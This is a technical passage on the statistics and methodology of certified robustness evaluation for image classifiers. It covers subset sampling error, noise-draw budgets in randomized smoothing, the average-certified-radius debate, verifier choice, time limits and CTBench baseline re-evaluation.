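### A worked example from the 2019 records

Cohen and colleagues' released record for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 lists 500 images. The classifier labels 300 of them (60%) correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The table splits the record into five consecutive blocks of 100 images.

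| Lines of the record | Positions in the test file | Certified at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0 to 1,980 | 66 |
| 101 to 200 | 2,000 to 3,980 | 56 |
| 201 to 300 | 4,000 to 5,980 | 66 |
| 301 to 400 | 6,000 to 7,980 | 57 |
| 401 to 500 | 8,000 to 9,980 | 55 |

Someone who certified only one of these runs would have reported between 55% and 66% for the same network with the same settings. Shorter runs vary more. Among the 20 runs of 25 lines, the number certified ranges from 12 (48%) to 21 (84%).

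A chi-square test shows whether this is more variation than chance would produce. For the runs of 100, the squared distances of the counts from the expected 60 add up to 36 + 16 + 36 + 9 + 25 = 122. Dividing by the variance expected by chance for one run, 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, gives 5.1. With five runs, chance alone gives a value at least this large about 28% of the time. For the runs of 25, the same calculation gives 76 / 6 = 12.7, and chance alone gives a value at least that large 86% of the time. Neither result suggests that some parts of the file are harder than others.

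The run with 21 of 25 is less exceptional as one of 20 runs than it would be by itself. A given run would reach 21 or more only about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 does so is about one in six.

The record contains only every 20th test image, so each run of 100 lines spans 2,000 positions in the file. The test could detect a large difference between fifths of the file, but it could easily miss a small one, because each run has a standard error of nearly five points.

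Taking every fifth line of the same record gives every 100th test image. The five possible starting lines give five subsets of 100 images, in which 58, 59, 57, 66 and 60 images are certified. This spread is also consistent with chance.

Two ways of selecting 100 images with the 2019 script give quite different results. A stride of 100 with no maximum selects the first of these subsets and gives 58%. A stride of 20 with a maximum of 2,000 selects the first 100 lines and gives 66%. This eight-point gap can arise without bias or a mistake in either command, since two separate random samples of 100 would typically differ by about seven points.

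### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the subset comes from a single random draw. For such a subset, it gives the right error for the full test set even if the file is sorted or full of duplicates, because the draw ignores the order. If the subset is a contiguous block of a sorted file, the formula can give an error that is far too small.

Similar images cause trouble when they enter a subset together. Suppose the subset consists of groups of $g$ images, such as digits by one writer or near-identical photographs, and that the verdicts within a group have correlation $\rho$. If the groups are a random selection from a large number of them, the standard error becomes

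$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(g-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

If $\rho=1$, each group gives only as much information as a single image, so 500 images in groups of five are equivalent to 100 independent images. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. In the second half of the MNIST test file, each writer supplied at least 100 digits on average, so a run of 500 may come from only five writers. If the correlation is 0.05, the factor in brackets is about 6, so the run is as informative as 84 independent digits and its standard error is 2.4 times what the simple formula gives.

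Near-duplicates in a test set also affect estimates for the second target, all possible images. Certifying all 10,000 images still gives the exact figure for that test set, but if many are near-duplicates, the set represents the wider population less well than its size suggests.

Choosing among several subsets after seeing the results breaks the assumption of a single draw. The best of five random subsets of 500 images exceeds the true figure by 1.2 standard errors on average, or about 2.5 points when the true figure is 60%. In the 2019 record, someone free to choose the starting image of a stride of 100 could have reported 66% for a network that certifies 60% of all 500 images. Fixing the subset before certifying anything prevents this.

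The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side also fails for very small subsets and for proportions near 0 or 1, where the possible results do not follow a bell curve. If a verifier certifies 2 of 100 images, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative values. If it certifies none, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the true share were known exactly.

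An exact interval avoids both problems. For $k$ certified images out of $m$, the Clopper–Pearson method, which the smoothing procedure also uses for its votes, finds limits $L$ and $U$ such that

$$P\bigl(X\ge k \mid p=L\bigr)=0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\bigl(X\le k \mid p=U\bigr)=0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number certified in $m$ independent draws. If $k=0$, the lower limit is 0, and if $k=m$, the upper limit is 1. Some examples:

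| Result | 1.96 standard errors | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% |
| 21 of 25 | 70% to 98% | 64% to 95% |

The last row is the exceptional run from the 2019 record. Its exact interval does not contain the 60% found on all 500 images. About one in 20 such intervals should miss, and the other 19 runs' intervals all contain the 60%, so the miss is not a fault of the method.

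When none of the $m$ tested images passes, a one-sided limit is more useful. With 95% confidence, the true share of images that would pass is at most $1-0.05^{1/m}$, which is close to $3/m$. That is about 3% for 100 images and 0.6% for 500. This limit applies only if some images could have passed. Smoothing cannot certify any image beyond the largest radius that the noise draws allow, so there is no sampling error to estimate there.

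When certified accuracy is low, its standard error is small in percentage points but large relative to the accuracy itself. At σ = 0.50 and radius 1.5, Cohen and colleagues' released summary gives 9% on 500 images, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. A rise from 8% to 9% would be a relative improvement of one eighth, but it corresponds to five images and is smaller than one standard error.

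## Dividing a compute budget between images and noise draws

The compute needed for randomized smoothing is proportional to the number of images times the number of noise draws per image. A budget of 50 million draws covers 500 images at the usual 100,000 draws each, or 5,000 images at 10,000. Using more images reduces the sampling error, while using more draws per image increases each image's certified radius, because the lower confidence bound moves closer to the image's true vote share, the fraction of all possible noisy copies that the network assigns to the leading class.

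### What fewer draws cost

With $n$ noise draws and failure probability $\alpha$, the certified radius cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$, even if the classifier predicts the same class on every draw. The table gives this cap for $\alpha=0.001$. The last column gives the estimated average drop in certified accuracy relative to unlimited draws.

| Noise draws | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Estimated average loss |
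|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 33 points |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 3.3 points |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.0 point |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 | 0.3 points |

The cap rises slowly with the number of draws. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes at least 218,000 draws per image, and certifying 5σ takes at least 24 million. The failure probability α matters much less, since reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the cap only as much as using a third fewer draws.

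At radii near the cap, a modest reduction in $n$ can look like a collapse in robustness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, certified 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0 using different numbers of draws. At radius 3.5, certified accuracy was 13.4% with 32,600 draws per image, where the cap is 3.52, and zero with 26,000, where the cap is 3.46.

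*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) is the source of the estimate in the last column, which puts the loss at no more than about $z_\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. Here $z_\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, which is 3.29 for $\alpha=0.001$. An image passes radius $r$ if its lower bound reaches the threshold $p_0=\Phi(r/\sigma)$. The bound typically lies $z_\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ below the true vote share $p$, a gap of at most $z_\alpha/(2\sqrt{n})$. An image loses its certificate only if the threshold falls inside this gap. Thresholds run from 0.5 to 1, a range of width 0.5, so the gap covers at most a fraction $z_\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ of that range.

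The 2024 paper applies this limit to every radius, assuming that vote shares are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, but its histograms show most of them close to 1. A later version, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applies the limit only to the average over all thresholds. That average mostly reflects small radii, because radii above 1.64σ take up only a tenth of the range of thresholds. The loss can be much greater at a single large radius.

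For the 2019 networks at σ = 0.5, Seferis and colleagues measured average losses below the estimate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 2025, Seferis and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They certified that it would keep refusing harmful requests if someone altered the attached picture. Using about 100 draws instead of 10,000 lowered certified accuracy by roughly 15%, while the formula allows a loss of 30 points.

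Chen and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, once with 99,000 noise draws per image and once with 11,000. With fewer draws, certified accuracy fell from 69.0% to 68.4% at radius 0.25, from 52.2% to 51.6% at radius 0.5, and from 39.4% to 36.8% at radius 0.75, which is 3σ. The estimated average loss of 2.1 points is too high for the two smaller radii and too low for the largest.

### One budget spent in two ways

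Suppose someone has 50 million noise draws to measure a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5. For a network trained only by adding random noise to its images, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the certified accuracies in the second column below, measured with 100,000 draws per image. The other columns are calculated and given in percentage points, and the standard errors assume a random subset of the 10,000 test images.

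| Radius | Certified accuracy | 500 images, 100,000 draws: standard error | 5,000 images, 10,000 draws: standard error | 5,000 images, 10,000 draws: loss from fewer draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1σ) | 45.7% | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 (3σ) | 9.4% | 1.3 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| 1.75 (3.5σ) | 4.8% | 0.9 | 0 | 4.8 |

To be certified at radius 0.5, an image needs about 84.5% of the votes with 100,000 draws and 85.2% with 10,000. The higher threshold has the same effect as raising the radius from 0.50 to 0.516 while keeping 100,000 draws. Certified accuracy falls by about 47 points per unit of radius in this region, so using 10,000 draws lowers it by 0.7 points. The plan with 5,000 images has a typical total error of 0.9 points, less than half that of the other plan.

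At radius 1.5, the plan with 500 images is better because an image can lose about 100 of its 100,000 votes and still be certified, whereas with 10,000 votes it can lose only three. At radius 1.75, the larger subset would have a certified accuracy of exactly zero, because 10,000 draws per image cannot certify a radius that large.

Sampling error from the choice of images can raise or lower the result, while using fewer noise draws almost always lowers it. A result from 10,000 draws is therefore conservative, but comparing it with a published result from 100,000 would put the method at a disadvantage.

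Away from the cap, there is a simple rule for dividing the budget. Let $B$ be the total number of draws, $p$ the certified accuracy, and $L/\sqrt{n}$ the loss compared with unlimited draws. With $B/n$ images, the total squared error is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,n}{B}+\frac{L^2}{n},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad n=L\sqrt{\frac{B}{p(1-p)}}.$$

The correction for a finite test set only subtracts a constant, so it does not change the best $n$. At radius 0.5 in the example, $L$ is about 1.1, and the best division is roughly 3,200 images with 15,500 draws each. With four times the budget, the number of images and the number of draws per image should both double.

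### Cheaper certificates and their conditions

Most images do not need 100,000 draws to show whether they pass a given radius. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, exploit this with a procedure that samples in stages. It guesses the class from an initial set of draws, as CERTIFY does, and then makes up to four attempts to settle the question at a preset radius $r$, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. Each attempt can end in three ways:

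- If the lower bound on the vote share is high enough for $r$, the procedure certifies the image.
- If an upper bound on the vote share is too low for $r$, it gives up on the image.
- Otherwise it moves to the next stage, or abstains if there are no stages left.

The guarantee requires fresh draws at every stage and a failure probability of $\alpha/4$ for each lower bound, which keeps the total chance of error at or below $\alpha$. Adding draws and recalculating an ordinary bound until the image passed would push that chance above $\alpha$. The last stage has 120,000 draws because the stricter bounds need about that many to keep the cap where it was. Giving up too early on an image can lower certified accuracy but cannot produce a false certificate.

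The largest saving was 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks at a radius of 1σ. For single networks at that radius, the saving was 20-fold with plain noise training and 34-fold with a method that makes predictions more consistent under noise. With the second method, only 1.8% of images reached the last stage. At 3σ, where an image needs a nearly unanimous vote, the savings for single networks fell to between fivefold and sixfold.

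At small radii, staging largely removes the need to choose between more images and more draws per image. A 20-fold saving reduces the average from 100,000 draws per image to 5,000, so 50 million draws cover the entire CIFAR-10 test set, and any one image can still use up to 100,000. At 3σ, the same budget covers about 3,000 images, compared with 500 without staging. But each run only tests whether images pass one chosen radius, so a full curve needs a separate run for every radius. Staging also doesn't give the individual radii needed to compute an average.

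Chen and colleagues still compute radii but choose a sample size for each image. They first use 1% of the maximum number of draws to estimate a rough interval for the vote share. A table prepared in advance then gives the smallest sample expected to reduce the radius by no more than a set amount, such as 0.05, for any vote share in that interval. Images with high vote shares get more draws because their radii depend most on the precision of the bound. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, this cut the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250.

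The limit on lost radius applies to the expected loss, and only if the true vote share lies in the rough interval. The certificate also has a weaker basis than CERTIFY's, because Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses the first draws to choose the sample size and then counts them again in the final bound. The standard bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so its failure probability of α is no longer guaranteed. Choosing the class from the first draws and computing the final bound only from fresh ones would restore the guarantee, and would add draws equal to at most 1% of the maximum sample size.

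Choosing the number of noise draws separately for each image can also raise the largest certifiable radius for the easiest images without increasing total compute. Chen and colleagues certified 29.8% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 and an average of about 144,000 draws per image, because some images received far more draws than the average. Giving every image 144,400 draws certified none at that radius.

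### Average certified radius and the case against it

Many papers reduce the curve of certified accuracy against radius to one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which equals the area under the curve. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test images, with zero for every image that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Sun and colleagues surveyed general-purpose smoothing methods published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. They found ten papers that presented a modified network or training method and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

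Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR because easy images dominate it. The radius formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ rises steeply as the vote share $p$ approaches 1. Raising an image's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, roughly as much as raising another image's share from 0 to 0.76. Raising a share from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, since the image still has no certificate.

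In their extreme example, one classifier always gives the same answer in a task with two equally common classes. It is right on half the images, with a unanimous vote each time. A second classifier is right on every image with a vote share of 0.9. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 draws (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With 100,000 draws, its ACR is about 1.91, against 1.27 for the second classifier. The example matters less for CIFAR-10, where a constant answer is right on only a tenth of the images. At σ = 1, a constant classifier would need about 150 million draws per image to reach the ACR of 0.534 that plain noise training achieves with 100,000.

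The evidence from real training methods is more relevant. One of the strongest is CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin presented in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022). It demands more robustness on images that the network already classifies reliably under noise, and less on the others. Sun and colleagues compared such methods with plain noise training and with a method of their own, designed to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. During training, it discards images with low vote shares, shows the network those with large radii more often, and searches for noise that still causes mistakes on easy images. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent:

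| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The method with the highest ACR was 9.4 percentage points less accurate at radius 0 than plain noise training. It also had the highest ACR at the other two noise levels Sun and colleagues tested, and on ImageNet it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over plain noise training. They also measured how strongly each image influences training. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones under plain noise training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

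However, concentrating on easy images did not always hurt the hard ones. At σ = 0.25, discarding low-share images, when used alone, lowered accuracy at radius 0 only from 81.3% to 81.2% and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius. The search for difficult noise caused most of the accuracy loss at this σ. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. Their results are a strong case against ranking methods by ACR alone, but they don't show that methods with a high ACR are bad. For a user who needs protection at radius 1.0, either of the newer methods in the table is a better choice than plain noise training.

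ACR also depends on the number of draws. Seferis and colleagues found that going from 10,000 draws to 1,000 lowered it by 13% to 19% for the 2019 CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues raised ACR from 0.770 to 0.794 without changing the network or the total number of draws, by moving draws from hard images to easy ones. Certified accuracy fell slightly at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

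As a replacement, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy that a method reaches at each radius with any noise level. This works if everyone uses the same $n$ and $\alpha$. When these settings differ, they suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with many draws. Readers can then work out the expected certified accuracy for their own settings without running the network. For example, with σ = 1.0, 100 draws and α = 0.01, an image needs a vote share of about 0.81 to pass radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues' network reaches that share on 31.6% of images, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

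Under the stricter standard, one network is better than another only if, for every vote share from 0.5 to 1, it has more images above that share, so many pairs have no winner. Plain noise training, for instance, remains the best method for shares between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels. This standard is less convenient than a single ranking, but it keeps a gain at large radii from hiding a loss at small ones.

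ACR on a small subset depends heavily on how many very easy images it includes. For CAT-RS at σ = 0.5, the 20.6% of images with a radius of at least 1.75 account for about half of the ACR. The published curve implies that the radii of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the ACR on 500 random images has a standard error of about 0.03. That is ten times the difference between the two best methods in the table, although testing both on the same images would cancel part of the error.

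Jeong and colleagues had earlier argued that ACR varies so little between training runs that single runs can be compared. They trained each of seven methods with five seeds. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of ACR ranged from 0.003 for CAT-RS to 0.021 for the least stable method, and CAT-RS led the next best method by 0.016. This supports their claim that CAT-RS has the higher ACR. But they used a subset of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the spread between seeds doesn't include the error from choosing those images. Low variation between runs also leaves open the later objection that ACR gives easy images too much weight.

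### Designing a subset for a limited budget

The largest radius in the planned results sets a minimum for $n$, the number of noise draws per image. An image can be certified at radius $r$ only if $n\ge\ln\alpha/\ln\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which is about 5,100 draws for 3σ at α = 0.001. At that minimum, a single vote for another class would make the image fail, so several times as many draws is better. If only one radius matters, staged sampling lets the same compute budget cover more images.

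The number of images should depend on the smallest difference that the experiment has to detect. Let $d$ be the difference in certified accuracy between two methods, and $q$ the share of images on which exactly one of them succeeds. If both methods run on the same $m$ random images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(q-d^2)/m}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

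$$m\approx 7.85\,\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}.$$

The table compares this with testing each method on its own random subset, for certified accuracies near 50%. Both columns omit the correction for a finite test set because they are for claims about images in general.

| Difference to detect | Images per method, separate subsets | Images, same subset and q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 300 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
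| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |

If two methods share a budget of 50 million draws, each gets 25 million. With $q$ = 10%, a comparison on 250 images at 100,000 draws per image can detect a difference of about 5.5 points, and one on 2,500 images at 10,000 draws per image can detect about 1.8 points. Both methods need the same $n$ and $\alpha$. A small pilot on images outside the test set can give a rough value for $q$.

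A simple random subset is enough, but stratifying by class is slightly more precise and needs no extra compute. On CIFAR-10, a stratified subset of 500 has 50 random images from each class. If certified accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, stratifying lowers the standard error from about 2.2 to 2.1 points. A subset of 500 images can't cover every ImageNet class, so one option is to pair neighbouring classes and draw one image at random from each pair.

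The list of images should be final before anyone sees a result on them, and nobody should use those images to tune either method. A practical way to fix the list is to shuffle the indices of all test images once, with a recorded seed, and certify the images in that order. If the budget runs out early, the finished images are still a random subset, as long as the decision to stop didn't depend on the results so far, and a later run can extend it. For a stratified subset, the same method works with a separate shuffle for each class, taking one image from each class in turn.

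## Verifiers, time limits and baselines

Verifiers use no random noise, but the share of images certified for the same network and test images still depends heavily on which verifier is used. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255 and certified 0.6%, 23.3% and 64.4% of the test images. All three figures are valid, because a weaker verifier only leaves more images undecided.

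### From loose bounds to a complete search

The weakest of the three uses interval arithmetic alone, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose a layer computes $Wx+b$, and each input $x_j$ lies within a distance $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. The outputs then lie within these intervals:

$$\text{centre: } Wc+b\qquad\qquad\text{half-width: } |W|\,r$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. Most layers then apply ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

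A network with two neurons shows how this loses information. An attacker can set its single input $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The neurons compute $a=\max(0,x)$ and $b=\max(0,-x)$, and the true class leads the only other class by a margin of $1.5-a-b$. IBP bounds $a$ and $b$ each between 0 and 1, so it bounds the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, the image gets no certificate. But at least one of $a$ and $b$ is always zero, so the margin is $1.5-|x|$, which never falls below 0.5, and the prediction is stable.

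Linear bounds avoid this mistake by expressing each limit in terms of $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $a$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $b$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. The $x$ cancels when these are added, so $a+b$ is at most 1, which proves a margin of at least 0.5. CROWN-IBP, the second of the three verifiers, uses intervals inside the network and linear bounds for its final output.

A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $b$ is exactly zero and even plain intervals are enough to prove a margin of at least 0.5. The case between −1 and 0 works the same way. With enough time, the verifier can keep splitting until every ReLU is fixed as on or off, which determines whether any given image is robust. MN-BAB, the third verifier, combines this search with tighter bounds.

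The gap between verifiers depends on how the network was trained. Mao and colleagues compared six kinds of certified training:

- IBP training minimises the worst loss that the interval bounds allow.
- CROWN-IBP training does the same with linear bounds.
- SABR uses intervals only on a small region around a point found by an attack.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
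- STAPS combines SABR and TAPS.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, in per cent. Each row is one network, and the last column is its accuracy under attack.

| Training | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BAB | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
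| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The order of the six methods under IBP is exactly the reverse of their order under MN-BAB, probably because the newer methods put less pressure on the network to keep its intervals narrow. In the MTL-IBP network, the interval loss had a weight of only 1%. Certifying these networks with IBP alone would make it look as if training methods had become worse over five years of research.

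The choice between two strong verifiers hardly matters. Mao and colleagues also compared MN-BAB with OVAL, another complete verifier, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One verifier succeeded where the other failed on 15 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255, so running both would have raised certified accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

### Time limits and undecided images

A verifier given more time can certify images it would otherwise leave undecided, so a method tested with a long time limit has an advantage over an older method whose published figure comes from a short limit.

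Verifiers can differ in their results even under the same time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of five programs that each had 100 seconds per task on the same 200 tasks from TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Undecided or wrong |
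|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| NeuralSAT | 116 | 37 | 47 |
| PyRAT | 68 | 35 | 97 |
| CORA | 0 | 5 | 195 |
| NNV | 0 | 1 | 199 |

The benchmark leaves out images that a simple linear-bound check can certify, so these counts are not certified accuracies. The gaps would be narrower on the full test set, which includes those easy images. The PyRAT team also chose a machine without a GPU, while the other four teams chose an equally priced machine with one.

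It is harder to determine how long the limit should be. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* uses five minutes per image because α,β-CROWN solved few further competition tasks after that point. But of the 2,575 tasks that α,β-CROWN solved in the main track, 1,570 came from four benchmarks with limits of 20 to 116 seconds, where it could not solve any tasks after five minutes. The small number of later solutions is therefore weak evidence that more time would not help.

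A limit in seconds also allows different amounts of computation on different machines. Mao and colleagues used the same 1,000-second limit throughout, but they certified their CIFAR-10 networks on an NVIDIA L4 card for 2/255 and an RTX 2080 Ti for 8/255. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 75 hours and left 328 images undecided. Those images alone would have taken 91 hours if each had run for the full 1,000 seconds, so the verifier apparently stopped early on some of them for another reason, and a longer limit might not have helped with those.

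The treatment of undecided images changes the result too. For the MTL-IBP network, there are three possible figures:

- Counting the 328 images as failures gives 64.4%, the certified accuracy.
- Leaving them out of the total gives 66.6%.
- Counting them as successes gives 67.7%, the accuracy under attack.

Only the lowest figure is a guarantee for the whole test set. Leaving out undecided images also removes hard cases from the total. Which images are removed depends on the verifier, so two methods would no longer be compared on the same test images. Publishing certified accuracy together with accuracy under attack avoids this, and the gap between the two shows the share of images still undecided.

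### CTBench and the strength of old baselines

Certifying a network can take days, so researchers who propose a new training method often copy the results for older methods from earlier papers. Those results may come from weaker verifiers, shorter time limits or less careful tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training, to compare the methods under the same conditions.

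They implemented all six methods in one codebase and trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each. They started training with a perturbation size of zero, raised it gradually to the target, and then continued training at that size. For certification, they ran IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and used MN-BAB, which takes more compute, only on images that the first two could not certify.

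While writing the library, they found two faults in earlier code. Both concern batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer using their mean and spread over a batch of training images.

One fault appeared when a batch was too large for the GPU's memory. The code split the batch into smaller parts and added up their gradients, but normalised each part with that part's own statistics. This defeated the purpose of splitting, because the quality of the statistics depends on batch size. CTBench computes the statistics from the full batch.

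The other fault is that the statistics changed in the middle of a training step. Earlier code computed the loss on clean images with the statistics of the current batch, but ran the attack and computed the robust loss with averages accumulated over many batches. In effect, the two losses belonged to slightly different networks. CTBench uses the current batch for both, which makes it possible to train on a mixture:

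$$\mathcal{L}=(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The last term is a penalty that stabilises training and reduces overfitting. Earlier code had to fix $w$ at 1, but Mao and colleagues tried values from 0.7 to 1. At small perturbation sizes, setting $w$ below 1 could raise both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin. They also tuned the strength of the penalty on large weights and the settings specific to each method.

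Each cell of the table gives the published certified accuracy, then CTBench's, in per cent. The MNIST perturbation sizes are fractions of the full pixel range.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 / 98.26 | 93.10 / 93.80 | 52.85 / 55.99 | 34.97 / 35.28 | 17.87 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 / 98.21 | 92.98 / 93.90 | 53.97 / 57.11 | 33.38 / 32.59 | 17.93 / 22.14 |
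| SABR | 98.22 / 98.40 | 93.40 / 93.68 | 62.84 / 63.61 | 35.13 / 35.34 | 20.46 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 / 98.52 | 93.62 / 93.95 | 61.56 / 61.27 | 35.10 / 35.25 | 20.82 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.37 / 98.47 | 93.51 / 93.64 | 62.98 / 64.21 | 34.65 / 35.11 | 22.16 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 / 98.37 | 93.62 / 93.90 | 63.24 / 64.41 | 35.44 / 35.41 | 26.09 / 27.73 |

CTBench's figure is higher than the published one in 26 of the 30 cases. It is lower for MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.1 (by 0.01 points), TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (0.29), and CROWN-IBP (0.79) and MTL-IBP (0.03) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The published figures had an advantage because each is the best of three training runs, while each CTBench figure comes from a single run.

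The older methods generally gained most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4, so most of the improvement claimed for the newer method is real. At 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13. On MNIST at 0.3, it shrank from 0.52 points to 0.10, or ten images out of 10,000. If the two networks' results differed on only 100 images, the standard error of that difference would also be 0.10 points. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP had been almost level with IBP at the bottom of the ranking, and it moved ahead of both SABR and TAPS.

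Part of the gain may come from the verifier rather than from better training. CTBench's IBP network reaches 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the full chain of verifiers, but 54.22% with intervals alone. If the published 52.85% came from an interval check, the stronger verifier would account for 1.77 of the 3.14 points and training for the other 1.37.

Mao and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate the effect of the code from that of the tuning, because the repaired code, CTBench, has settings that the old code lacked. Their partial checks give mixed results. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, CTBench gives 93.18% with the published settings, against a published 93.10%, and tuning raises this to 93.80%, so nearly all of the gain in this case comes from tuning. But when they trained a smaller five-layer network with the same settings in both codebases, IBP reached 92.88% in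 CTBench and only 81.81% in the old code. They had tuned those settings in CTBench for the larger network, which may have put the old code at a disadvantage.

Some of the gains came with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, STAPS gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy but lost 2.7 points on clean images, and CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 and lost 3.9. The tuning also seems to have used the same images as the final results. For IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list certified accuracies of 55.45%, 55.99%, 55.01% and 54.11% for four strengths of the weight penalty, and the highest appears in the main results. Choosing the best of several results on the same images makes the figure slightly too high, though not by enough to explain the gain over the published 52.85%.

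### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Certificates normally describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ equals 1 in both. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

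Rounding can break a certificate in two ways. The verifier's calculation may put a bound just on the wrong side of zero, or the network in use may behave differently from the exact-arithmetic network in the proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results for an already trained network, and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

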